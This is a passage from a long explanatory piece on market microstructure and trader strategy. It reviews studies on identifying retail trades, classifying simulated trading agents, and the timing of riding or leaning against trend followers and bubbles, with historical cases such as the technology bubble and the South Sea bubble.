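Two groups of researchers checked the method against trades they knew to be retail. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, placed 85,000 trades through six retail brokerage accounts. The method identified 35% of them as retail and got the direction (buy or sell) wrong for 28% of those. When the researchers instead inferred direction by comparing each trade's price with the midpoint of the best quotes, direction errors fell to 5%, but the method still identified only 35% of the trades.

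*Difficulties in obtaining a representative sample of retail trades from public data* (Battalio, Jennings and colleagues, 2024) uses records of more than 53 million retail trades that one or more wholesalers filled in May 2022. The method recognised fewer than 28% of them, because about 40% had no fraction of a cent in the price and another 32% had one too close to a half cent. It got the direction wrong in only 6 to 9% of the trades it did recognise. Battalio and colleagues suspect that Barber and colleagues found a higher error rate because of the particular orders they placed, most of them for about \$100 of stock.

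Direction errors shrink the measured imbalance between buying and selling. If a fraction $e$ of trades have the wrong direction, and errors are equally common for buys and sells, then

$$\text{measured imbalance}=(1-2e)\times\text{true imbalance}$$

A true imbalance of 20% shows up as 9% if 28% of trade directions are wrong, and as 18% if 5% are. Anyone who knows the error rate $e$ can correct for this on average. Barber and colleagues report that the imbalance measured with the original method was uninformative for 30% of stocks, and this correction would not fix that.

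Institutional trades that the method labels as retail are harder to correct for. Battalio and colleagues collected 2.4 million institutional trades with fractional-cent prices, and the method labelled 87% of them retail. That sample contains only trades with the feature the method looks for, so it overstates the error rate for institutional trades in general. In other samples the rate depended on the venue. The method mislabelled about a third of the trades in one investment bank's private trading system, and 6% of the trades a Colorado pension fund made in private systems or directly with dealers.

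Mislabeling even a modest share of institutional trades as retail matters, because the method misses most of the real retail trades. Suppose a stock has 1,000 retail trades and 500 institutional trades off the exchanges, and the method labels 28% of the retail trades and a third of the institutional ones as retail. Then 167 of the 447 trades labeled retail, or 37%, are institutional. In the investment bank's data, Battalio and colleagues found that the imbalance in trades labeled retail leaned in the same direction as the institutions' trading. A forecaster using that imbalance to measure naive buying would partly be measuring purchases by funds building positions.

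Whether retail orders still seem to predict returns also depends on how they are measured. Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2024), in *Revisiting Boehmer et al. (2021)*, repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2021. With the original method, the predictable difference in returns fell from 5.8% a year in 2010–2015 to 3.1%, and a strategy of buying the shares with the most retail buying and selling those with the least stopped making money. With the midpoint method, the difference fell only from 6.3% to 5.6%. Much of the apparent decline was probably due to the original method becoming less accurate.

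### Recognising a strategy from its orders

Whether an account belongs to a person or a fund is weak evidence of its strategy, because either can follow trends or buy on value. Labeling orders by strategy could help forecast how traders will respond to the next price move, and researchers have tried this with classifiers trained on simulated markets.

In *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets*, an early example, Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues (2019) first tested whether modelling rivals helps at all, in a setting where it is easy. Ten bidders compete for an item over 50 rounds. In each round, all bid in secret, the highest bidder wins and pays that bid, and everyone then sees all the bids. Eight bidders draw their bids at random from fixed distributions. The other two learn by trial and error, and both value the item more than the other eight do. One only adjusts its bids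 according to what they earn. The other also estimates each rival's distribution of bids from past bids and looks for the best reply.

The bidder with explicit models won 58.2% of the rounds, the plain learner 34.5%, and the eight random bidders 7.3% between them. Winning more rounds doesn't always mean more profit. The winner earns the item's value minus the bid, so anyone can win more often by bidding more and earning less each time. If the item is worth 1, a bidder who wins 58.2% of rounds by bidding 0.9 earns 0.058 per round, while one who wins 34.5% by bidding 0.8 earns 0.069. The experiment shows that modeling rivals changes how a learner bids, but not that it increases profit. The setting is also easier than an exchange, because each bid identifies its bidder and eight of the rivals never change their strategy.

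Mahfouz and colleagues then simulated an order book by adding artificial traders to a replay of one day's orders for IBM shares. These were 67 market makers, 500 "liquidity consumers" who bought and sold at random, 500 momentum traders and 500 mean-reversion traders, who bet that a price far from its recent average will return to it. A small neural network took one order at a time, together with the state of the order book just before it, and predicted which type of trader had placed the order. It was right for 88% of the test orders, compared with 25% for guessing.

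The network did worst at separating momentum traders from mean-reversion traders, the pair that matters most for predicting whether a price move will continue. This is unsurprising, because the momentum traders compare the average of the last 20 prices with the average of the last 50, but the network received only the last five. It could therefore recognise the style of an order, such as its size and distance from the best price, more easily than the reason for it. The simulation had no value investors, so the 88% doesn't cover them.

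Their sequel, *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets* (Mahfouz, Balch and colleagues, 2021), used a harder test, in which classifiers trained on three simulated days were tested on the next two. The table shows F-scores, which combine the share of a type's orders that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that type that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

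| Type of trader | Neural network | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Market takers, who split up large orders | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Directional traders | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Background traders | 0.65 | 0.67 |

AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple rules, did about as well as the network. Mahfouz and colleagues think the network scored low on directional traders, whose decisions depend on past prices, partly because it has no memory.

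A larger problem is that the classifier never has to make the two distinctions that the strategy mix depends on. Its "directional" category includes both momentum traders, who follow trends, and mean-reversion traders, who trade against them, so a perfect score would not show which way these traders respond to a price rise. Its "background" category combines 100 value investors with 5,000 naive traders who buy or sell at random.

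### Following a trader over many orders

A single order reveals little about a rule that depends on price history, but a long record of one trader's orders can reveal a lot. Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*, tested this with 1,590 artificial traders in 15 categories. The categories were three kinds of market maker, three of market taker, four of value investor, four of "chartist" (two that followed trends and two that bet against them) and one large group of naive traders. The researchers simulated 40 sessions of 20 hours and summarised each trader's whole record in a session with 18 numbers.

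Nine of the numbers are ordinary statistics, such as the average order size, the time between orders and the share of orders the trader cancelled. The other nine include what Wilinski and colleagues call a directed trend. For each order, they multiply the recent price change by +1 for a buy and −1 for a sell, then average over all the trader's orders. The average is positive for a trend follower and negative for a contrarian.

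They compared two ways of sorting the traders. Supervised classification learns from examples labeled with the correct category. Clustering gets no labels and groups traders with similar numbers, which is closer to what a researcher with real records can do. They also made a noisier version of the records by mixing the orders of two naive traders into those of every other trader.

| Share of traders sorted correctly | All 18 numbers | 9 ordinary numbers |
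|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99% | 85% |
| Supervised, noisy records | 91% | 58% |
| Clustering, 9 groups | 94% | 74% |
| Clustering, 9 groups, noisy records | 63% | 62% |
| Clustering, 15 groups | 75% | 76% |

Two thirds of the traders in the clean records are naive, so labelling everyone naive would score 67%. The supervised method (a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between categories) scored 85% with the nine ordinary numbers but didn't correctly identify any value investors. With all 18 numbers, it found between 31% and 82% of each kind of trader. Value investors are the hardest to recognise because they respond to an estimate of value that the market data don't contain.

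Wilinski and colleagues tried to use news to identify value investors. The fundamental value in their simulation jumps three times per session, as if a company were making announcements at known times with unknown results. They measured whether each trader's orders shortly after a jump were profitable. This helped less than they had hoped, and mainly to distinguish one kind of value investor from another. The directed trend over long periods was more useful, because value investors as a group push the price towards its new value and so appear to trade with the long trend. This signal could mislead in a market where trend followers trade on the same timescale.

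The 94% score for clustering overstates how well the method works. With nine groups, it put naive traders and market takers together and all the value investors into one group, and Wilinski and colleagues counted these as correct. They also needed the true categories to label the groups. With fifteen groups, the score fell to 75%.

The cluster labelled "value investors" contained three quarters of the real value investors, but only about a third of its members were value investors. A researcher who estimated the mix by counting its members would conclude that 5.5% of traders were value investors, when the true figure was 2.5%.

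### From simulated labels to a real market

Even an accurate classifier gives a biased estimate of the mix if it learned from a different one. Mahfouz and colleagues trained their 2019 network on equal numbers of orders from each type. Suppose that such a classifier recognises 88% of momentum orders and wrongly labels 4% of everyone else's orders as momentum. If momentum traders place 5% of the orders in a real market, the classifier will put the label on

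$$0.05\times0.88+0.95\times0.04=8.2\%$$

of them, and barely half of those labels will be right. The correction is simple arithmetic. Subtracting 4% and dividing by 84% brings 8.2% back to 5%. But it needs the classifier's error rates in the real market, and finding those takes real orders whose type somebody knows.

Simulated traders are also easier to sort than people. Each follows a fixed rule with its own typical order size, timing and cancellation habits, and a classifier can learn these artifacts of the programming. Wilinski and colleagues gave most of their traders the same average order size to keep the task from being too easy. They note that real investors change strategy, play different roles at different times and interpret the same information differently, and they expect accuracy to drop under realistic conditions. Some real traders also place orders to mislead anyone watching.

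Anonymity is the most serious obstacle, because the 99% accuracy depends on knowing which orders belong to the same trader, and an exchange's public record doesn't include this. An outsider can still calculate a directed trend, but only as an average over everybody's orders. That average shows the balance between trend followers and contrarians, which price statistics already estimate, but not how much money is on each side. Even so, Mahfouz and colleagues suggest that repeated patterns in the orders may expose iceberg orders, which are large orders that show only a small part of their size at a time.

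Exchanges and regulators don't face this obstacle because their order records identify the traders. Mahfouz and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these records to track the proportions of different kinds of participant for signs of trouble. Brokers also know their own clients. Wilinski and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Cont and colleagues clustered the clients of a major broker by their order flow. Even with real data and known identities, the study had no true categories to check the groups against.

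In markets where a client asks several dealers for a price, as is common for assets that rarely trade, each dealer also knows who the client is and can sort clients by how their past trades turned out. In the Glosten and Milgrom example, a dealer can then use a different $\alpha$ for each client, quoting \$99.50 and \$100.50 to one whose orders are 5% likely to be informed and \$95 and \$105 to one whose orders are 50% likely to be. For the same reason, wholesalers can offer retail customers better prices than the public quotes, as long as retail orders carry less information than the average order on an exchange.

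A wholesaler that fills orders from many brokers learns which shares retail investors are buying before anyone else can work it out from trade reports. Larry Tabb of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in Markets Media's *The Incredible Shrinking Market*, considers this an advantage over the rest of the market. Wholesalers match most retail share orders internally, so those orders never appear in an exchange's order book.

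## How should the estimate change when to buy and sell?

A trader can use prices, orders and news to estimate the probability that each type of trader dominates a market, but the estimate is useful only if it changes a trade. When value investors dominate, a mispriced asset returns to value within days, so a trader has to act quickly. When naive traders dominate, the same mispricing can last for years, and a trader who bets against it has to survive losses while it gets worse. When trend followers dominate, the price can keep moving away from value, and a trader profits by buying early and selling before the crowd stops buying. Riding means trading with a predictable crowd ahead of its next orders, and leaning means trading against it.

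### How long a mispricing lasts

Suppose value investors close half of any gap between price and value each day. A share trades 2% below value, and the round-trip cost (the cost of opening and closing a position) is 0.1%. Someone who buys at once can expect to keep 1.9%. After two days the gap is down to 0.5%, which leaves a new buyer a profit of 0.4%. After five days the gap is 0.06%, less than the round-trip cost.

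If a share still looks 2% cheap after a week in this market, the trader has probably overestimated its value, because other value investors would have bought a cheap share by then. The trader should therefore buy a share as soon as it looks cheap or not buy it at all.

Gaps in stock indices close far more slowly. Majewski and colleagues estimate that value investors close about 1.5% of the gap each month, so half of it takes nearly four years to disappear. Suppose the US index is about 18% below value. Value investors push it up by 0.3% in the first month, while naive trading typically moves it by 4.3% in either direction. On these figures, and ignoring trend followers, even a trader whose estimate of value is exactly right faces a 41% chance that the gap will be wider after one year and a 31% chance after five.

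De Long and colleagues described this risk in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. Professional managers have a further problem, which Shleifer and Vishny analysed in 1997 and *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) summarises. If the gap widens, the manager reports a loss, some clients withdraw their money, and the manager has to sell when the asset is cheapest. A manager who foresees this invests only part of the fund.

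The size of the first purchase matters even without withdrawals. Suppose a share is worth \$100 and trades at \$80, and a fund has \$100 million. It can invest everything now, or invest half and keep the rest in case the price falls to \$60. The table gives the fund's final value in millions of dollars.

| | Price goes straight to \$100 | Price falls to \$60, then rises to \$100 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest everything at \$80 | 125 | 125 |
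| Invest half at \$80, and half at \$60 if it gets there | 112.5 | 145.8 |

If the two paths are equally likely, holding half back earns slightly more on average (129 against 125). The fund that holds back is also down 12.5% at the worst point instead of 25%, and can pay departing clients in cash. Borrowing makes losses larger. A trader who buys \$5 of shares for every \$1 of their own loses everything if the price falls from \$80 to \$64, even if the price later recovers to \$100.

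### A rule for the next day

For trend followers and contrarians, the estimate translates directly into a rule for the next day's trade. In the earlier worked example, the daily news scale was 3%, and feedback pushed the price by $\beta = 0.3\%$, with the last move if trend followers dominated and against it if contrarians did. Let $P_T$ and $P_C$ be the probabilities of these two cases. After a day on which the price rose,

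$$\text{expected next return} = \beta\,(P_T - P_C)$$

With a round-trip cost of $c = 0.1\%$, a trader who plans to hold for one day should buy if

$$P_T - P_C > \frac{c}{\beta} = \frac{0.1}{0.3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If $P_C - P_T$ is greater than one third, the trader should sell instead. In between, the forecast gain doesn't cover the cost of trading. After a day when the price fell, the buy and sell rules are reversed.

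| Evidence | $P_T$ | $P_C$ | Difference | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rises in a row, one group must dominate | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | +0.01% |
| Six rises in a row, possibly no net feedback | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.02% |
| 240 days with 19 more repeats than flips, possibly no net feedback | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.63 | +0.09% |

The first two rows use the same prices, but the trader should buy in one and stay out in the other. The only difference is whether the trader allowed beforehand for the possibility that neither group dominates. A trader who allows for it needs eight rises in a row before buying.

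The gains are small compared with the daily noise. Even if the trader is certain that trend followers dominate, a one-day trade earns only 0.2% on average after costs, with a standard deviation of 3%. The trader needs about 900 such trades before the average profit is twice its standard error.

Two practical details change the threshold more than most refinements of the estimate would. One is how long the trader holds. Suppose the trader buys after a rise and holds until the first fall. If trend followers dominate, the position lasts 2.2 days on average and earns 0.65% before costs. If contrarians dominate, it lasts 1.9 days and loses 0.56%. The trader pays the 0.1% cost only once, so the required $P_T$ drops from 0.67 to 0.54 when one of the two groups must dominate.

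The rule also assumes that the trader buys before any of the crowd's orders arrive. If the trader's orders are mixed in with the crowd's, the trader pays a price that already includes about half of the push. On a one-day trade, the average gain before costs is then only 0.16% if trend followers dominate, and the required $P_T$ rises to 0.79, so a slow trader needs a much better estimate than a fast one.

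The trade's own price impact limits its size. In the first section's trend-heavy market, the expected move was 40 cents and each share moved the price by a cent, so a trader who buys $q$ shares makes $q(40-q)$ cents. The profit peaks at \$4 with 20 shares, half the 40 shares at which price impact would cancel the whole expected move. A less confident forecast justifies a proportionally smaller trade.

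### Buying ahead of trend followers

The one-day rule assumes the crowd's next order is fixed. If traders who foresee the order buy in advance, their buying raises the price, and trend followers respond by ordering more. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, conclude that informed speculators can then push prices further from value. Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model in a form that is easy to work through with numbers.

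Everyone initially thinks a share is worth \$100. At date 1, speculators learn news that raises its expected value to \$110. Other investors learn the news at date 2. The share pays out at date 3, and the payout may be above or below \$110. At date 2, trend followers buy, and want 5 shares for every dollar the price rose up to date 1. Everyone else at date 2 wants to hold 10 shares for every dollar the price is below \$110, and sells short (sells borrowed shares) if it is above.

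1. Suppose speculators push the price to \$110 at date 1. Trend followers then want 50 shares at date 2. The others will sell 50 shares only if the price is \$5 above value, so the price at date 2 is \$115.
2. Speculators who foresee this buy at date 1 until the price is \$115. Trend followers now want 75 shares, which takes the price at date 2 to \$117.50.
3. Speculators buy more, and so on. The process stops at \$120, where the price no longer rises between date 1 and date 2.

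In general, with $v$ for the starting value, $\Phi$ for the news, $a$ for the other traders' response to mispricing and $b$ for the trend followers' response to a rise, the price is

$$p_1 = p_2 = v + \frac{a}{a-b}\,\Phi$$

Here $b$ is half of $a$, so the price moves by twice the news. If $b$ were 80% of $a$, it would move by five times the news. Without speculators, the price would stay at \$100 at date 1, so trend followers would have no rise to react to, and the price at date 2 would be \$110.

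Trend followers end up with 100 shares that cost \$120 each and pay out \$110 on average, an expected loss of \$1,000. The traders who sold them the shares expect to gain the same amount. But the speculators make nothing by buying ahead of the crowd, because they all learned the news together and competed until the price at date 1 equalled the price at date 2. They profit from being short at the end, and Arnold and Brunner point out that the extra \$10 per share can be seen as a fair payment for the risk of a high payout. A trader who foresees the crowd's buying can profit from the price rise only by buying before other traders with the same forecast.

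Arnold and Brunner add more trading dates and find that, without speculators, how the price moves depends on the crowd's memory. In the table, everyone except the speculators learns the news at date 2, trading ends at date 5, and the response sizes are the same as before.

| Price at date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speculators, crowd reacts to the whole rise | \$100 | \$110 | \$115 | \$117.50 | \$118.75 |
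| No speculators, crowd reacts only to the latest change | \$100 | \$110 | \$115 | \$112.50 | \$108.75 |
| Speculators, crowd reacts to the whole rise | \$120 | \$120 | \$120 | \$120 | \$120 |
| Speculators, crowd reacts only to the latest change | \$110 | \$110 | \$110 | \$110 | \$110 |

In the last row, speculators make the price more stable. The crowd buys at date 2 and sells again at date 3, well before the payout. Whoever sold to the crowd can buy the shares back without taking any risk, so they don't demand a higher price.

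A small rider would find the best opportunities in the two markets without speculators. If the crowd has a long memory, a rider who buys at \$110 can sell at any later date for a profit. If its memory is short, the rider has to sell at date 3 and would have a loss by date 5. To time the trade, a trader therefore needs to know the size of the trend-following crowd, how far back it looks, and how many other traders are riding it. If the price jumps on news and then stays flat, other riders have probably taken the profit already.

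### When to leave a bubble

In the De Long model, speculators know when the asset will pay out, but someone riding a real bubble doesn't know when it will end, and it may end because others riding it sell. Hedge funds faced this problem with technology shares in the late 1990s. Abreu and Brunnermeier model it as a timing problem among informed traders who cannot see one another's plans.

In their model, a price grows at a rate $g$, faster than the interest rate $r$. For a while, the asset's value justifies the growth. At some unknown moment the value starts to grow more slowly, and a bubble begins. Informed traders notice one after another, and none of them knows whether they noticed early or late. Enthusiastic traders keep buying, but they can absorb only a limited amount of selling. Once the informed traders' sales exceed that limit, the price drops to the asset's value, so only those who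 sold earlier get the high price.

An informed trader compares the gain from staying a little longer with the risk of a crash. Let $B$ be the share of the price that is bubble, and $h$ the crash hazard, meaning the chance of a crash per unit of time if none has happened yet. The trader should hold as long as

$$h < \frac{g-r}{B}$$

Suppose the price grows 30 percentage points a year faster than the interest rate and half of the price is bubble. The trader should hold while the hazard of the bubble bursting is below 0.6 a year, or 5% a month. At that hazard, holding for another month earns 2.5% more than the interest rate but carries a 5% chance of losing 50%, so the expected gain equals the expected loss.

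The hazard depends on what the other informed traders do, and they all face the same decision. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that there is only one equilibrium, in which each trader waits a fixed time after noticing the bubble and then sells everything. If selling is what bursts the bubble, its share of the price at the crash is

$$B^* = (g-r)\,\frac{1-e^{-\theta m}}{\theta}$$

Here $m$ is the time from the bubble's start until enough traders have noticed the bubble to burst it, and $1/\theta$ is the average time for which value justifies the fast growth. In the table, the growth gap stays at 30 points, $1/\theta$ is ten years, and informed traders notice the bubble at an even rate over four years.

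| Share of informed traders whose selling the crowd can absorb | Time each one rides after noticing | Fall in price at the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 weeks | 29% |
| 50% | 7 months | 54% |
| 75% | 2 years | 78% |

The first column is a kind of estimate of the strategy mix, since it compares the enthusiastic crowd's money with that of informed traders. A larger crowd justifies a much longer ride, but overestimating its size is costly. If the true share is 50% and one trader believes it is 75%, that trader plans to ride for two years and gets out in time only if they are among the first 15% to notice. With the right estimate, they would only need to be in the first half.

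Even with the right estimate, riding the bubble is a poor choice for anyone who dislikes risk. In the middle row, a trader who has just noticed the bubble can sell at once or wait seven months. Waiting gives a 74% chance of about 20% more money, after allowing for interest, and a 26% chance of losing about half. The average gain is only 2%. The traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model still wait because the model assumes that they care only about the average gain. Abreu and Brunnermeier expect that risk-averse traders would sell gradually, and an ordinary investor should probably do the same.

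If informed traders' opinions about timing differ enough, they never sell in large enough numbers to burst the bubble. It then lasts until it reaches its maximum size and bursts for some outside reason.

Public events also change when to sell. In an extension of the model, news with no bearing on value can cause a crash because informed traders use it as a signal to sell together. If too few of them have noticed the bubble by then, the price holds, and everyone learns that the bubble started later than many feared. Even traders who had left earlier buy back, and for a while selling by informed traders cannot burst the bubble. A sharp price drop that fails to turn into a crash has the same effect. So a trader still in the market after a failed sell-off has a reason to stay a little longer, provided the growth comes from a bubble of this kind.

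### Why leaning can lose

Instead of following the crowd, a trader can bet that it is wrong. Aldridge shows that if nothing in the market pulls the price back, this bet loses on average, no matter how wrong the crowd is.

In that model, a herd of trend followers pushes the price by 0.3 of a typical news move each period. Other traders can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. A position lasts one period, and opening and closing it costs 0.2 in the same units. The exchange collects each period's orders into a batch and fills them in random order, so on average a trader's price is halfway through the batch's move.

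A lone rider buys alongside the herd after a rise, so it misses half of the herd's push and gains the other half, which is 0.15. It sells halfway through the next batch. The herd is buying again with a probability of about 0.62, in which case the rider gains another 0.15. Otherwise it loses 0.15. The next batch therefore adds 0.035 on average, for a total of 0.185. This is below the fee of 0.2, so a lone rider loses money on average.

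Riding becomes profitable when enough other traders do it. Riders who buy just after the price changes direction make the new direction more likely to last, so the herd trades for another round. If all the other traders ride (a mass of 1, compared with the herd's 0.3), the direction lasts with a probability of 0.72 and a rider earns 0.216 before the fee. Riding breaks even at a mass of about 0.21. In a simulation where traders learned from their profits, a market that started with 15% riders ended with 0.9%, and one that started with 40% ended with 98%.

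This contrasts with the toy market described earlier, where trend followers earned less as their numbers grew, because Aldridge's model makes different assumptions about trading. Its riders all get the same average price, the effects of their own buying and selling on that price cancel out, and the herd never runs out of money. In the De Long model, speculators compete to buy early, which removes the profit from riding. A real exchange fills orders one after another, so late riders pay more than early ones, and the De Long result is probably the better guide. Even in Aldridge's model the profit is small. With everyone riding, it is 0.016 after the fee, which would be 0.05% per trade for an asset that typically moves 3%.

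A leaner takes the opposite position to a rider, so a lone leaner loses 0.185 before the fee and 0.385 after it. The leaner loses even without the fee because the herd's pushes on the price are permanent. The price in this market has no particular level to return to, so a large rise doesn't make a fall more likely.

An anchor, meaning an outside source of value, changes this. If the same token trades at \$102 on one exchange and \$100 on another, a trader can sell on the first, buy on the second, and make nearly \$2 whatever other traders do next. The payout at the end of the De Long model is a less certain anchor. Speculators in that model are willing to sell to trend followers at \$120 because they know the share will soon pay about \$110.

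When value investors provide the anchor, their effect can go straight into the one-day rule. Suppose they close a fraction $k$ of the gap each day. After a rise,

$$\text{expected next return} = \beta\,(P_T - P_C) - k \times \text{gap}$$

where the gap is how far the price is above value. Suppose the trader is sure that trend followers outweigh contrarians, $\beta$ is 0.3%, $k$ is 5% and the round-trip cost is 0.1%.

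| Price above value by | Expected next return | Best action after a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.30% | Buy |
| 4% | +0.10% | Break-even for buying |
| 6% | 0 | Stay out |
| 8% | −0.10% | Break-even for selling |
| 10% | −0.20% | Sell |

With the same estimate of the crowd, a trader should ride its push when the gap is small and lean against it when the gap is large. Safari and Schmidhuber's finding that weak trends continue and strong ones reverse fits this pattern. But the rule depends heavily on $k$. For stock indices, closing 1.5% of the gap a month means closing about 0.07% of it a day, so no realistic gap would outweigh a daily push of 0.3%. The anchor is almost no help to a day-to-day trader in that market. Leaning against the crowd there is profitable only if the position is small enough to hold for years.

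Traders can also profit by trading against the herd if somebody pays them to. In another part of Aldridge's model, market makers take the other side of the herd's orders and earn a spread of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.185 they lose on the position when there are no riders and they absorb few orders. If they absorb all the herd's orders, they stay until the riders' mass reaches 0.51, then all leave at once and return only after it has fallen below 0.21. Runs of falling prices become about 12% longer when they leave. A rider therefore can't count on market makers to take the other side of a sale when the most riders want to get out.

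### What knowing rivals' models is worth

*Higher-Order Simulations* (Peffer and Llacay, 2007) tested whether a trader can profit from knowing how others decide. In its simulated market for two similar bonds, twenty investment funds estimate each bond's value and buy when it is cheap. Up to twenty "reactive" traders bet that the latest change in the difference between the two prices will continue. One strategic trader uses the same rule, but applies it to a forecast of the next price difference instead of the last one observed.

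The strategic trader works out what each fund thinks the bonds are worth from the fund's past orders and the amount of capital it commits to its strategy. The strategic trader also knows the reactive traders' trading rule, and so can add up everyone's expected orders and forecast prices by applying the rule that turns orders into prices.

The strategic trader's advantage depended on how predictable its rivals were. When the funds reacted only to the latest value and there was one reactive trader, prices followed the funds' randomly changing valuations, and knowing the funds' method helped the strategic trader only slightly. When the funds averaged values over 15 periods and there were twenty reactive traders, the strategic trader made much more accurate forecasts and steady gains, while the reactive traders made almost nothing.

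Peffer and Llacay then gave traders a risk limit. Value-at-risk estimates the loss that a portfolio has, say, a 99% chance of not exceeding, and many institutions cap it. When a trader in the simulation reaches the cap, it has to cut its orders, which causes abrupt price changes. A strategic trader who understood how the funds valued bonds but didn't know about their limits consistently lost money. One who also knew about the limits made steady profits, even when the funds' valuations were harder to predict. Each of these results comes from a single simulated history of 200 periods. Across 10,000 histories, the informed trader's lead over the reactive traders was small without risk limits and considerable with them.

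A real trader would have to infer everything that the strategic trader knew. When orders are anonymous, the trader can't recover each fund's opinion of value, but might keep some of the advantage because the forecast needs only the total of everyone's orders. How much remains depends on how much of the next price move the trader can predict. If a trade moves the price in proportion to its size and the trader chooses the best size for each trade, the profit from a forecast is proportional to the square of the expected move. Average profit is then proportional to the share of price variation that the forecasts explain. Majewski and colleagues' model explains about 7% of the variation in monthly returns, partly with hindsight. By this estimate, a trader using it would earn at most about 7% of what a trader with perfect forecasts would earn, before fixed trading costs.

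Risk limits are even harder to infer. They don't affect orders in calm periods, so a trader can learn almost nothing about them from years of prices in a quiet market. A trader could guess that funds use value-at-risk, a common method, but would not know how large a loss would force each fund to sell. In the simulation, the trader who had the funds' valuations right but their limits wrong lost money. A trader who has inferred only how rivals value assets should therefore cut positions when volatility rises, because that is when limits are most likely to force those rivals to sell.

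## Have human traders profited from predicting other traders?

Peffer and Llacay's simulated trader made money because it started out knowing its rivals' rules. Human traders have to guess, and few write down what they expect other traders to do before acting on it. Researchers therefore have to infer those expectations from what people bought and when they sold. Some investors have traded as if they foresaw the crowd's next move, and made money, but their records rarely show why. A fund that sells a share just before the price collapses may have foreseen that buyers were about to run out, but it may also have known something bad about the company, or been lucky. Lucky traders are also more likely to stay in business and leave records.

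### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Technology shares on the US Nasdaq exchange soared until March 2000 and then crashed. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tracked 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000 using the holdings reports that large investors in US shares must file with the regulator every quarter. They chose managers from lists published before 1998, so a fund's later success could not affect whether it entered the sample. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

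The hedge funds bought into the bubble instead of betting against it. In the third quarter of 1999 they raised technology from 16% to 29% of their shareholdings, while its share of the whole market rose only from 14% to 17%. Technology shares then nearly doubled in price in five months. At the peak the funds had 31% of their portfolio in technology, compared with 21% for the market.

The quarterly reports leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for them in the funds' monthly returns. A fund with large hidden bets against technology would have lost money when technology beat the market, but the largest funds tended to gain. Only the funds that specialise in short selling had the opposite exposure, and they did not bet heavily against technology until after July 1999.

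The funds' timing was best in individual shares, which peaked at different times. One quarter before a technology share's peak, hedge funds held 0.54% of the company on average. By the end of the peak quarter they held 0.40%, and they kept selling as the price fell by around 20% a quarter. They moved the money into technology shares that were still rising, so their total technology holdings did not drop sharply when the bubble burst.

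A portfolio that copied the funds' technology holdings each quarter beat similar shares by 4.5% over the next quarter. The comparison shares were matched on company size, price-to-sales ratio and recent returns, so buying recent winners would not explain the gap. The funds' other Nasdaq shares beat their comparison group by only 0.55%, and their shares on the other main US exchanges beat theirs by 0.24%.

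Brunnermeier and Nagel take this as a sign that the funds could partly predict the enthusiasm of less sophisticated investors. If the funds only had better information about companies, they should have done well in other shares too. But technology companies were unusually hard to value, so good information may have been worth more there. Holdings data don't show whether a manager sold because they expected a company's sales to disappoint or because they expected buyers of its shares to run out of money.

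Luck is also hard to rule out. The sample covers only 12 quarters, and a copying portfolio with no real advantage would end up at least this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. The funds' decisions weren't independent either. Five managers held about 60% of the sample's shares at the start of 1998, and one of them, Soros Fund Management, went from under 20% technology to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999. Much of the industry's well-timed move may have come from Soros alone. A few months earlier, Soros had bet too soon that internet shares would fall.

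Tiger Management, another of the five, had almost no technology shares in 1999 and probably held a small net bet against them. It was right that these shares were overvalued, but clients withdrew about a quarter of its main offshore fund's assets in the last three months of 1999. Tiger announced in March 2000 that it would liquidate, just as technology prices began to fall. Shleifer and Vishny described this problem. Tiger needed good estimates of both the shares' value and how long the buying would continue.

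Others were on the losing side of these trades. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that when technology shares turned in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought faster than before. Professional managers weren't all on the winning side. Greenwood and Nagel, in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that younger mutual fund managers bought technology shares during the rise and sold them during the fall, while older managers did not chase the trend. Both the younger managers and the hedge funds held a lot of technology shares in early 2000, but the hedge funds sold many of theirs before those shares fell.

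An outsider could also have profited from watching the hedge funds. Reports of their holdings become public about 45 days after each quarter ends, but a portfolio built from reports that were a full quarter old still beat similar shares by 2.7% a quarter. Copying skilled traders requires knowing which traders are skilled, but not why they trade.

### A bank in the South Sea bubble

Shares in Britain's South Sea Company soared and then collapsed in 1720. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) studies the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a London bank that bought the shares during the rise and profited. The paper argues that the bank knew the shares were in a bubble when it bought them.

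This evidence comes closer than the hedge fund data to showing that a trader predicted other traders. Someone who believes a share is overpriced and still buys it must expect others to pay more later. Temin and Voth also rule out some other reasons for joining a bubble, since the bank could bet on a fall and did not face Tiger's problem with clients. They conclude that investors' enthusiasm was predictable enough to make riding the bubble worthwhile.

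This evidence comes from one bank in one bubble. Historians can read the bank's ledgers partly because it survived, and it is now C. Hoare & Co. Other investors may have judged the crowd the same way in 1720 but sold a few weeks too late and left no records. Researchers would also need those investors' accounts to know whether riding the bubble was profitable on average.

### Measuring the size of the momentum crowd

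Neither case shows how riders could have measured the crowd. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, propose a measure of crowding in momentum trading. Momentum traders buy the shares that rose most over the past year and sell short the ones that did worst. They cannot easily tell how many others are doing the same, because the crowd's buying pushes up recent winners and makes the signal look stronger.

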